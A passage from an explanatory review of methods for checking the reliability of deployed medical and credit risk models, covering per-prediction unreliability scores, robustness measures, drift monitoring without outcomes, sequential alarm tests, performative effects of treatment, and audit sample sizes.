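2. Generate at least a million artificial patients for each group from a multivariate normal distribution with those means and covariances.
3. Run the artificial patients through GRACE and record how often each predicted risk occurs in each group.
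4. Divide the frequency of the real patient's predicted risk among the artificial patients who died by its frequency among those who survived. Call this ratio L.
5. Combine L with the overall death rate π:

second estimate = πL / (πL + 1 − π)

Suppose GRACE gives a patient a risk of 0.40, and this value is five times as common among the artificial patients who died as among those who survived. With a death rate of 7.5%, the second estimate is 0.29, so the unreliability is 0.11. This is about the cut-off for the most unreliable 1% of GRACE predictions.

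Myers and colleagues used data on 43,063 patients from the GRACE registry, which covered 94 hospitals in 14 countries. Of these patients, 13,777 came from the group used to develop the GRACE score, and the other 29,286 were used for testing. In the half of the test patients with higher unreliability, the score tended to overestimate the risk of death, and its accuracy and AUROC were lower than in the other half. In the most unreliable 1%, it underestimated the risk and performed much worse. A second model, for stroke in hospital, also underestimated the risk in its most unreliable 1%, but only 85 of the 16,618 patients in that dataset had a stroke.

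The fall in AUROC is weaker evidence than it looks. L depends only on the predicted risk, so two patients with the same GRACE risk get the same unreliability even if their records differ. The second estimate also ranked patients almost exactly as GRACE did, with an AUROC of 0.8123 against 0.8124. Flagging the top 1% therefore selects particular ranges of predicted risk. Even a perfectly calibrated model would rank patients poorly within a narrow range, because the patients' risks are so similar. The underestimated deaths are better evidence of a fault, since they show that GRACE's risks were wrong in the flagged ranges.

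For the same reason, this score can't distinguish a mistyped record from a correct one with the same predicted risk. Myers and colleagues also describe a version that calculates the second estimate from the patient's full record, which could tell the two apart, but they used the other version because it is easier to calculate. They warn that a low unreliability score is not reassuring, because the two estimates can agree and both be wrong.

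### How much error a prediction can tolerate

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, give the theory behind the stability measures that they later tested on tabular data. These measures need a generative classifier, meaning one that also learns how common each kind of record is. The simplest is naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within a class:

probability of class c and record f = p(c) × p(f₁ | c) × … × p(f_N | c)

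To test a prediction, they replace each estimated distribution p with a mixture, (1 − ε)p + εp*, where p* can be any distribution at all. The local robustness is the smallest ε for which some choice of these distributions stops the predicted class from being the clear winner. The worst choice puts all of p* on the values that favour the runner-up. With t = ε / (1 − ε), the runner-up c₂ then catches the predicted class c₁ when:

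(p(c₂) + t) × (p(f₁ | c₂) + t) × … × (p(f_N | c₂) + t) = p(c₁) × p(f₁ | c₁) × … × p(f_N | c₁)

Suppose a bank predicts repayment from a single feature, and 90% of its past borrowers repaid. One applicant has a value that occurs in 20% of borrowers who repaid and 50% of those who defaulted. Another has a rarer value, which occurs in 2% and 5% of those groups. The model predicts repayment for both with 78% confidence. The local robustness is 0.14 for the first applicant but 0.06 for the second, because a small error in the estimates matters more when the value is rare.

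Detavernier and De Bock first tested the method on artificial data. Their 2026 comparison used 14 real datasets and six uncertainty scores, including confidence. They ranked the predictions by each score, removed the least reliable ones step by step, and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. With naive Bayes and ordinary training data, local robustness was the best score on 6 of the 14 datasets. When they cut the training data to 50 cases and replaced 20% of its feature values at random, local robustness was best on 9. The table shows the average accuracy in this harder setting for the four datasets about credit or heart disease.

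| Dataset | Confidence | Best of the six uncertainty scores | Local robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.756 | 0.757 | 0.776 |
| Australian credit | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.861 |
| Heart disease | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.769 |
| SPECT heart scans | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.913 |

Local robustness did clearly better on the two credit datasets, made almost no difference for heart disease, and did worse on the heart scans. Each figure is an average over only seven random splits of the data, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

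The training data contained wrong values, but the test cases were correct. The experiment therefore simulates a bank building its model from a small, error-filled database, rather than receiving a mistyped application. Detavernier and De Bock also removed all continuous features, so the results don't show how the method would handle blood tests or incomes recorded as exact numbers.

### What each method needs

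| Method | Training records | Retraining | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | no | no | a realistic noise level |
| Bootstrap | yes | at least 200 times | the full development procedure |
| New random seeds | yes | 100 times in Miller and Blume's study | the full development procedure |
| Myers and colleagues' score | summary statistics only | no | the outcome rate in the training data |
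| Local robustness | no | no | a generative model and its internal probabilities |

A hospital that has bought a finished model can usually run only the noise test, unless the supplier publishes the summary statistics that Myers and colleagues' method needs. Local robustness takes little computing, but its use is limited because few risk models are generative. Novelty detectors such as autoencoders also need the training records, but not the outcomes.

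All of these methods can be used before the new patient's outcome is known, but retraining relies on the outcomes of earlier patients. For a ten-year risk, those patients' records are at least ten years old. The bootstrap models are all trained on patients from that same group, so close agreement between them doesn't show that the risks are still right for today's patients.

Developers could give hospitals the 200 bootstrap models along with the original. A hospital would then score each new patient with all of them, which takes about as much computing as a noise test with 200 copies and doesn't require anyone to share patient records. It could also track the average disagreement between the models each month as a warning of changes in its patients.

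## Monitoring deployed models before outcomes arrive

A hospital that scores 1,000 patients a month for an outcome within a year has about 12,000 predictions awaiting outcomes at any time. It can run a perturbation test on each one and look for changes from one month's patients to the next. Disagreement between retrained models is one possible warning sign, but a hospital can track several others using only the inputs and the finished model.

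### What a hospital can watch

A sudden change in a measurement's average, or in how often it is missing, often means that equipment or software has changed. Rukat, Lange and colleagues describe a software library that checks such statistics in *Towards Automated Data Quality Management for Machine Learning*. They find it hard to decide automatically which statistics to check and when to raise an alarm. As an experimental solution, they forecast each column's statistics from earlier batches and compare every new batch with the forecast.

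Another suggestion is to predict each value from the rest of its record. If a system starts writing a country as "us" instead of "US", the prediction model will give the new spelling a low probability, and the software can raise a warning. The method has trouble with rare values, because a correct value the model has seldom or never seen also gets a low probability.

A change in the inputs may be harmless. Rukat and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores one of its features, so monitoring the inputs would raise a needless alarm when that feature shifts. The hospital should therefore also watch the predicted risks, including their average, the share above the treatment threshold, and the batch shift under a fixed amount of noise.

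The hospital can also monitor the number of flagged cases. If the perturbation test normally flags 4% of 1,000 patients a month, the hospital should expect about 40 flags, and chance alone would keep the number between 28 and 52 in about 95% of months. A month with 70 flags or only five deserves investigation. If a laboratory starts sending all its results in the wrong unit, most predictions could look very stable and the flags would nearly disappear.

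### A change that leaves the inputs alone

Suppose the model from the worked example is exactly right for 10,000 patients and predicts that about 650 of them will have the outcome. Then a more dangerous strain of an infection doubles the odds of the outcome at every value of z, without changing anyone's z. About 1,170 patients now have the outcome, but the model still predicts about 650. The inputs, predicted risks, spreads and flip rates are all unchanged.

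Better monitoring of these signals can't detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes if the inputs keep the same distribution. The signals depend only on the inputs, the model and the noise that the tester adds, so their distributions stay the same too. An alarm is then exactly as likely as it would be if nothing had changed, however many patients the hospital monitors.

Many real changes affect the inputs as well. A recession that makes borrowers more likely to default may also increase their card balances, and a bank can see the higher balances straight away. But the bank can't tell from the balances alone how much riskier a borrower with a given balance has become.

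### Learning to estimate accuracy from outputs

A change in predicted risks is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the model was when similar changes occurred in the past. *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data* (Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann, 2020) creates examples of such changes by damaging records whose outcomes are already known. The method resembles a perturbation test on a whole group, except that the known outcomes make it possible to measure how much each kind of damage reduces accuracy.

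The procedure, which Redyuk, Schelter and colleagues (2019) had introduced in *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Machine Learning Models*, has six steps:

1. Someone who knows the data lists the errors that are likely to occur, such as missing values or values in the wrong column.
2. The tester makes many copies of a labelled dataset that the developers did not use for training, and adds these errors to each copy.
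3. The tester runs the risk model on every copy.
4. For each copy, the tester records the model's accuracy and a summary of its outputs.
5. The tester trains a second model to predict the accuracy from the summary.
6. When new cases arrive, the tester summarises their outputs, uses the second model to estimate the accuracy, and raises an alarm if the estimate is too low.

*PerformancePredictor*, a public version of the method from the bank BBVA, summarises the outputs with 21 numbers: the lowest, the highest, and every fifth percentile in between. The second model is a small random forest. The tester doesn't need access to the risk model's internals, so a hospital could use the method on a model it has bought, if it has suitable records with outcomes.

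Redyuk and colleagues tested a logistic regression and a neural network on three datasets with four kinds of damage: missing values, extreme numbers, swapped values and deliberate attacks. In most cases, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 0.01, or one percentage point, which was precise enough to distinguish slight declines from what they call "catastrophic failures". Schelter and colleagues later reported reliable estimates in most cases, and better results than several other methods even when the new data contained errors nobody had specified.

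The quality of the estimates still depends on the artificial errors. Suppose a model's average predicted risk rises from 6.5% to 8%. The cause could be a faulty analyser, which makes the predictions worse, or the arrival of sicker patients, for whom the predictions may still be accurate. If every artificial example with higher predicted risks came from a faulty analyser, the second model would probably estimate a drop in accuracy in both situations. It also cannot learn to detect a change in the link between inputs and outcomes, because adding errors to the inputs does not reproduce such a change.

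The evidence on unexpected changes is mixed. *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022) trained several kinds of performance predictor on artificial errors and tested them on new populations in ten tabular datasets. Predictors built on standard measures of data shift did not generalise, while those that predicted the model's errors did consistently better. BBVA warns users that the method works best when they know in advance how the inputs may change, and that it can't detect every drop in performance. Its software can compare new inputs with old ones and create artificial errors to match, so users have to guess less, but this still requires a visible change in the inputs.

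The method estimates accuracy for a whole batch. Rukat and colleagues list this as a shortcoming because an alarm doesn't show which records or features caused the problem. A hospital could use the method to decide when to investigate, then use range checks to look for the faulty records.

### Estimating accuracy from stability or confidence

Kalita and Singh tested whether stability under small image changes could be used to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled, damaged images. They used a method called average thresholded confidence. For example, if a model is right for 86% of labelled images, the tester finds the confidence level that 86% of those images exceed. If 70% of the new images exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

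These estimates were wrong by an average of 0.049, or about five percentage points, when they were based on confidence. The average error rose to 0.124 when Kalita and Singh replaced confidence with their combined stability score. Using the average confidence directly as the estimate, with no threshold, gave an error of 0.091, still lower than with stability.

They also built alarms for damaged images, setting the cut-off on some kinds of damage and testing it on others. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real problems detected and the share of normal cases that raised no alarm. Random guessing would score 0.5.

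| Signal | Balanced accuracy of the alarm |
|---|---|
| Combined stability score | 0.72 |
| Label stability | 0.76 |
| Margin | 0.91 |
| Confidence | 0.94 |

For image classifiers, then, the model's ordinary outputs are the better signal to monitor, except perhaps when noise has inflated its confidence.

### Alarms that allow for repeated checks

A hospital that checks its model every month will eventually get a false alarm by chance. If each check has a 5% chance of one, twelve independent checks have a 46% chance of at least one. Podkopaev and Ramdas deal with this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) by using bounds that hold for all the checks together. Their test raises an alarm when:

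lower bound on the average error since deployment > upper bound on the original error + tolerance

The error can be any measure between 0 and 1, such as the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. The test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, but the bounds make it conservative. With 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment and a 5% chance that the bound is wrong, a common formula puts the upper bound √[ln(1 / 0.05) / (2 × 1,000)] = 0.039 above the measured error.

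Averaging the error since deployment also makes the test slower to detect an increase. If the error is 0.10 for two years and then doubles to 0.20, the average after another six months is only 0.12. The test can use delayed outcomes, but waiting for them also delays its alarms.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the test for models whose new outcomes are not yet available. Their method works as follows:

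1. Train a second model on labelled cases to predict how large the risk model's error will be for each case.
2. Using other labelled cases, choose what counts as a large error and set a cut-off on the predicted error. At most 20% of the cases above the cut-off may turn out to have small errors. Within that limit, the cut-off should catch as many of the large errors as possible.
3. Measure the share of new cases above the cut-off.
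4. Subtract the share of false positives found among the labelled cases, allow for chance, and compare the result with the original share of correctly identified large errors.

Suppose 10% of the labelled cases are above the cut-off, 8% with large errors and 2% with small ones (false positives). If 18% of new cases are above it, subtracting that 2% leaves 16% with large errors, twice the original share. This assumes that false positives still make up no more than 2% of all cases. If they had risen to 10%, the share of large errors would still be 8% and the alarm would be false. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their experiments. In the others, false positives often exceeded their original share by less than one percentage point.

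They tested the method on house prices, bicycle rentals, home-equity credit and a health survey. To create harmful changes, they removed most of one part of the training data, such as cases with high values of a feature, and gradually brought those cases back after deployment. The method detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that put the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

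These figures are less directly comparable than they seem. Amoukou and colleagues called a change harmful if the same kind of test would have raised an alarm when run on the true outcomes, so each method had its own list of harmful changes. Of 7,273 changes, 2,971 counted as harmful for the new method and 1,218 for the simpler one.

Amoukou and colleagues also ran a harder test on census data. They trained a model in each US state, and in Puerto Rico, to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 in 2014. They then applied each model to the other places and to data from 2014 to 2018. The new method detected 48% of the harmful changes, on average about 430 cases after the change began, and 2% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1% of the harmful changes. An alarm from the new method was therefore good evidence of a problem, but the method missed too many harmful changes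 for the lack of an alarm to be good evidence that a model still worked. Some of the missed changes may have been very small, since any increase in error counted as harmful.

The second model doesn't have to predict errors accurately. In the tests on prices, rentals, credit and health, it explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. Amoukou and colleagues note that any score related to the error could replace it, so a tester could use the spread of predictions under noise if that spread identified large errors better than the predicted risk does.

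### Disagreement as an alarm

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes D3M, a method that measures disagreement without retraining the model. D3M uses a neural network whose last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each patient. The tester can draw many alternative sets of predictions from these ranges and measure how often each set differs from the main predictions.

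The tester first does this for groups of patients like those in the training data, recording the highest disagreement in each group. A new group triggers an alarm if its highest disagreement is greater than those of, for example, 90% of the earlier groups. The hospital doesn't need to keep the training records. But the developers have to build the network this way, so a hospital can't add the method to a finished score such as GRACE.

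The table shows how often three methods detected a harmful change when a heart-disease model moved to different hospitals. Detectron is an earlier method that retrains models to disagree on the new patients. The classifier test trains a model to tell new patients from old ones, but doesn't check whether the risk model has become less accurate.

| Method | 10 patients | 20 patients | 50 patients |
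|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Detectron | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Classifier test | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.98 |

D3M did best with 10 patients and worst with 50. Its results varied a lot between ten repeated runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 for groups of 50. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that users may need larger groups. On microscope images of lymph nodes from different hospitals, the method was much more dependable and detected 99% of changes with 50 images.

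They also predicted death within 14 days for patients in general internal medicine. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms, while other methods raised more. Hospital staff soon start to ignore a monitor that reacts to every harmless change. In another experiment, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52, then added increasing numbers of patients from other age groups. Accuracy fell clearly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the problem.

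Nguyen and colleagues' proof that D3M detects harmful changes relies on certain assumptions about the change. Like every method that receives no new outcomes, D3M can't detect a change that doesn't affect the inputs.

### Adding a few true outcomes

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true outcomes with many predicted ones. A second model predicts the missing outcomes, and the cases with true outcomes show how far those predictions distort the estimated error. In its simplest form:

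estimated error = error on the unlabelled cases, using predicted outcomes + (true error on the labelled cases − error on the same cases, using predicted outcomes)

Suppose the predicted outcomes give an error rate of 8% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, they give 7%, but the true error rate is 10%. The corrected estimate is 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%. If the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, this estimate is right on average even when the second model is poor, though a better model makes it more precise.

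Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a test that used only the labelled cases. A method that used no labels raised no alarm. In an experiment with a question-answering language model, the error passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test that used only labelled cases did so at about step 530.

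Using predicted outcomes therefore shortened the delay by 20% in one experiment and 12% in the other, which is useful if each label requires an expert's time. The tests allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a hospital that wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer.

Unlike the methods without labels, this one can detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, because it uses labelled cases. However, it requires true outcomes from the same period as the unlabelled cases. If an expert can determine the outcome from a patient's notes, the hospital can get these labels quickly. But when the outcome is death within a year, nobody can label this month's survivors yet, and labelled patients from last year do not satisfy the method's assumptions about the current population.

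### How long it takes to validate the flags

A hospital that uses a perturbation test also needs to check whether the predictions it flags are unreliable. Suppose the hospital scores 1,000 patients a month, flags 4% of them, and waits 12 months for each outcome. The flagged patients have an average predicted risk of 5%, and the hospital wants to know whether their actual event rate is twice as high, at 10%.

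An evaluation should compare the event rate among flagged patients with their own predicted risks, not with the event rate among unflagged patients. When most risks are below 0.5, the spread tends to be larger for patients with higher risks, so flagged patients would have a higher event rate than the others even if every prediction were right.

Let p₀ be the predicted rate and p₁ the higher rate that the hospital wants to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the number of flagged cases needed is approximately:

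n = { [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / (p₁ − p₀) }²

With p₀ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.10:

n = [(1.96 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.300) / 0.05]² ≈ 185

The hospital flags 40 patients a month, so it takes 185 / 40 = 4.6 months to collect the 185 it needs. The last patient needs another 12 months of follow-up, which makes about 17 months in total. The hospital would then expect 9 events among the 185 patients if the predictions were right, and 18 or 19 if the real rate were double.

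Smaller errors take much longer to detect. If the real rate were 7.5%, the hospital would need 674 flagged patients and about 29 months. For a ten-year outcome, detecting even the doubled rate would take ten years and five months. Most of that time is follow-up, which scoring more patients can't shorten.

The test could also miss errors that cancel out. If half of the flagged patients had a real risk of 1% and the other half 9%, their average would still be 5%, even though nearly every prediction was wrong. With more data, the hospital could divide the flagged patients by predicted risk or by the reason for the flag and check each group.

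If the hospital has kept its old inputs, it can avoid the wait by running the perturbation test on patients whose outcomes it already knows. It would need about 4,600 past patients to find 185 that the model would have flagged. This is probably the best place to start, though the result applies to the patients and equipment of at least a year ago.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Waiting for outcomes doesn't solve the problem if the prediction has changed them. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses TREWS, a system that predicts the risk of septic shock under standard care. TREWS reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics.

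Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100 patients each have a 40% risk of an outcome without treatment. Doctors treat 80 of them, and the treatment halves the risk. About 16 treated patients and 8 untreated ones have the outcome, so the overall rate is 24%, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. If its developers then lowered the predictions, doctors might stop treating patients who need treatment.

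One simple answer is to check the predictions only in untreated patients. In this example, 8 of the 20 untreated patients had the outcome, which matches the predicted 40%. But untreated patients mostly have low predicted risks, so a model that has started to fail for high-risk patients can still look accurate across the whole group. Feng and colleagues found that monitoring a model's overall error rate in untreated patients could greatly delay an alarm.

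Analysts often correct for such an imbalance by giving more weight to untreated patients of the kinds doctors usually treat. If doctors treat 99% of the patients at a certain risk, each untreated one has to represent 100 patients, so a single unusual outcome can distort the result. The problem gets worse as the model improves and doctors follow it more closely. The weights also depend on how much doctors trust the model, which may change over time.

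Feng and colleagues instead compare predicted and observed risks among untreated patients with the same predicted risk. They prove that this can work under either of two conditions. One is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This is true if doctors decide using only the predicted risk, but not if they also consider how sick each patient looks.

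The other condition allows for such judgement, provided that the difference it makes stays constant. Suppose doctors always pick out the sickest patients at a predicted risk of 40%, leaving an untreated group with an actual risk of 30%. If that group's event rate later rises to 40%, the hospital can conclude that risk has increased by ten percentage points for everyone at that predicted risk. That conclusion is wrong if doctors have instead become worse at recognising the sickest patients. The hospital can't tell which explanation is right from the outcomes of untreated patients alone.

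The flags from a perturbation test can cause the same difficulty, because the more events doctors prevent among flagged patients, the harder it is to prove that the flags were right. In the validation example, suppose the real event rate among flagged patients is 10%, but doctors review these patients and prevent 40% of the events. The observed rate falls to 6%. Distinguishing 6% from 5% would take about 3,900 flagged patients, who would take more than eight years to collect.

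The hospital can prevent this by calculating the flags for the first five months without showing them to anyone. Doctors would still act on the predicted risks, so some outcomes would change, but not because of the flags. A test on old records has the same advantage, because nobody knew at the time which patients the test would flag.

### Audits and early outcomes

Hospitals can check whether flags identify wrong inputs without waiting for outcomes, because staff can compare flagged records with the original laboratory reports on the same day. If 1% of ordinary records contain a serious error and the hospital hopes the rate among flagged records is 10%, one month's 40 flagged records would often be enough to tell. Three or more errors would turn up about 78% of the time if the rate were 10%, but less than 1% of the time if it were 1%.

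The audit should include unflagged records, because badly mistyped values often give very stable predictions. Each group's error rate then needs to be weighted by the group's share of all records. Suppose staff check 40 records from each group and find four errors in the flagged group and one in the unflagged group. The unweighted error rate is 5 out of 80, or 6.3%. But flagged records make up only 4% of the total, so the estimated rate for the whole hospital is 0.04 × 10% + 0.96 × 2.5% = 2.8%.

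Choosing carefully which records to label can reduce the work. *Active Bayesian Assessment for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) describes a way to pick the cases whose labels would most reduce uncertainty about the model's performance. In experiments on images and text, this method needed significantly fewer labels than other methods. An audit of diagnoses could use the same approach, since a specialist can review the chosen patients' notes, but a model that predicts future events can't be checked this way until those outcomes are known.

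For those outcomes, the tester can look for an event that often precedes the final one. A bank that predicts default within a year could count the borrowers who fall 30 days behind within three months. Suppose 10% of borrowers like the flagged ones normally fall that far behind, and the bank wants to detect a rate of 20%. By the same formula, it needs 86 flagged borrowers. If it flags 40 a month, it would have an answer in about five months instead of 17.

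The early event has to keep its usual relationship with the final outcome. If the bank starts offering payment holidays, fewer borrowers will fall behind in the first three months, but just as many may default later. As each group of loans reaches 12 months, the bank can check whether the relationship has changed by counting how many of the borrowers who fell behind early went on to default, and how many of the others did.
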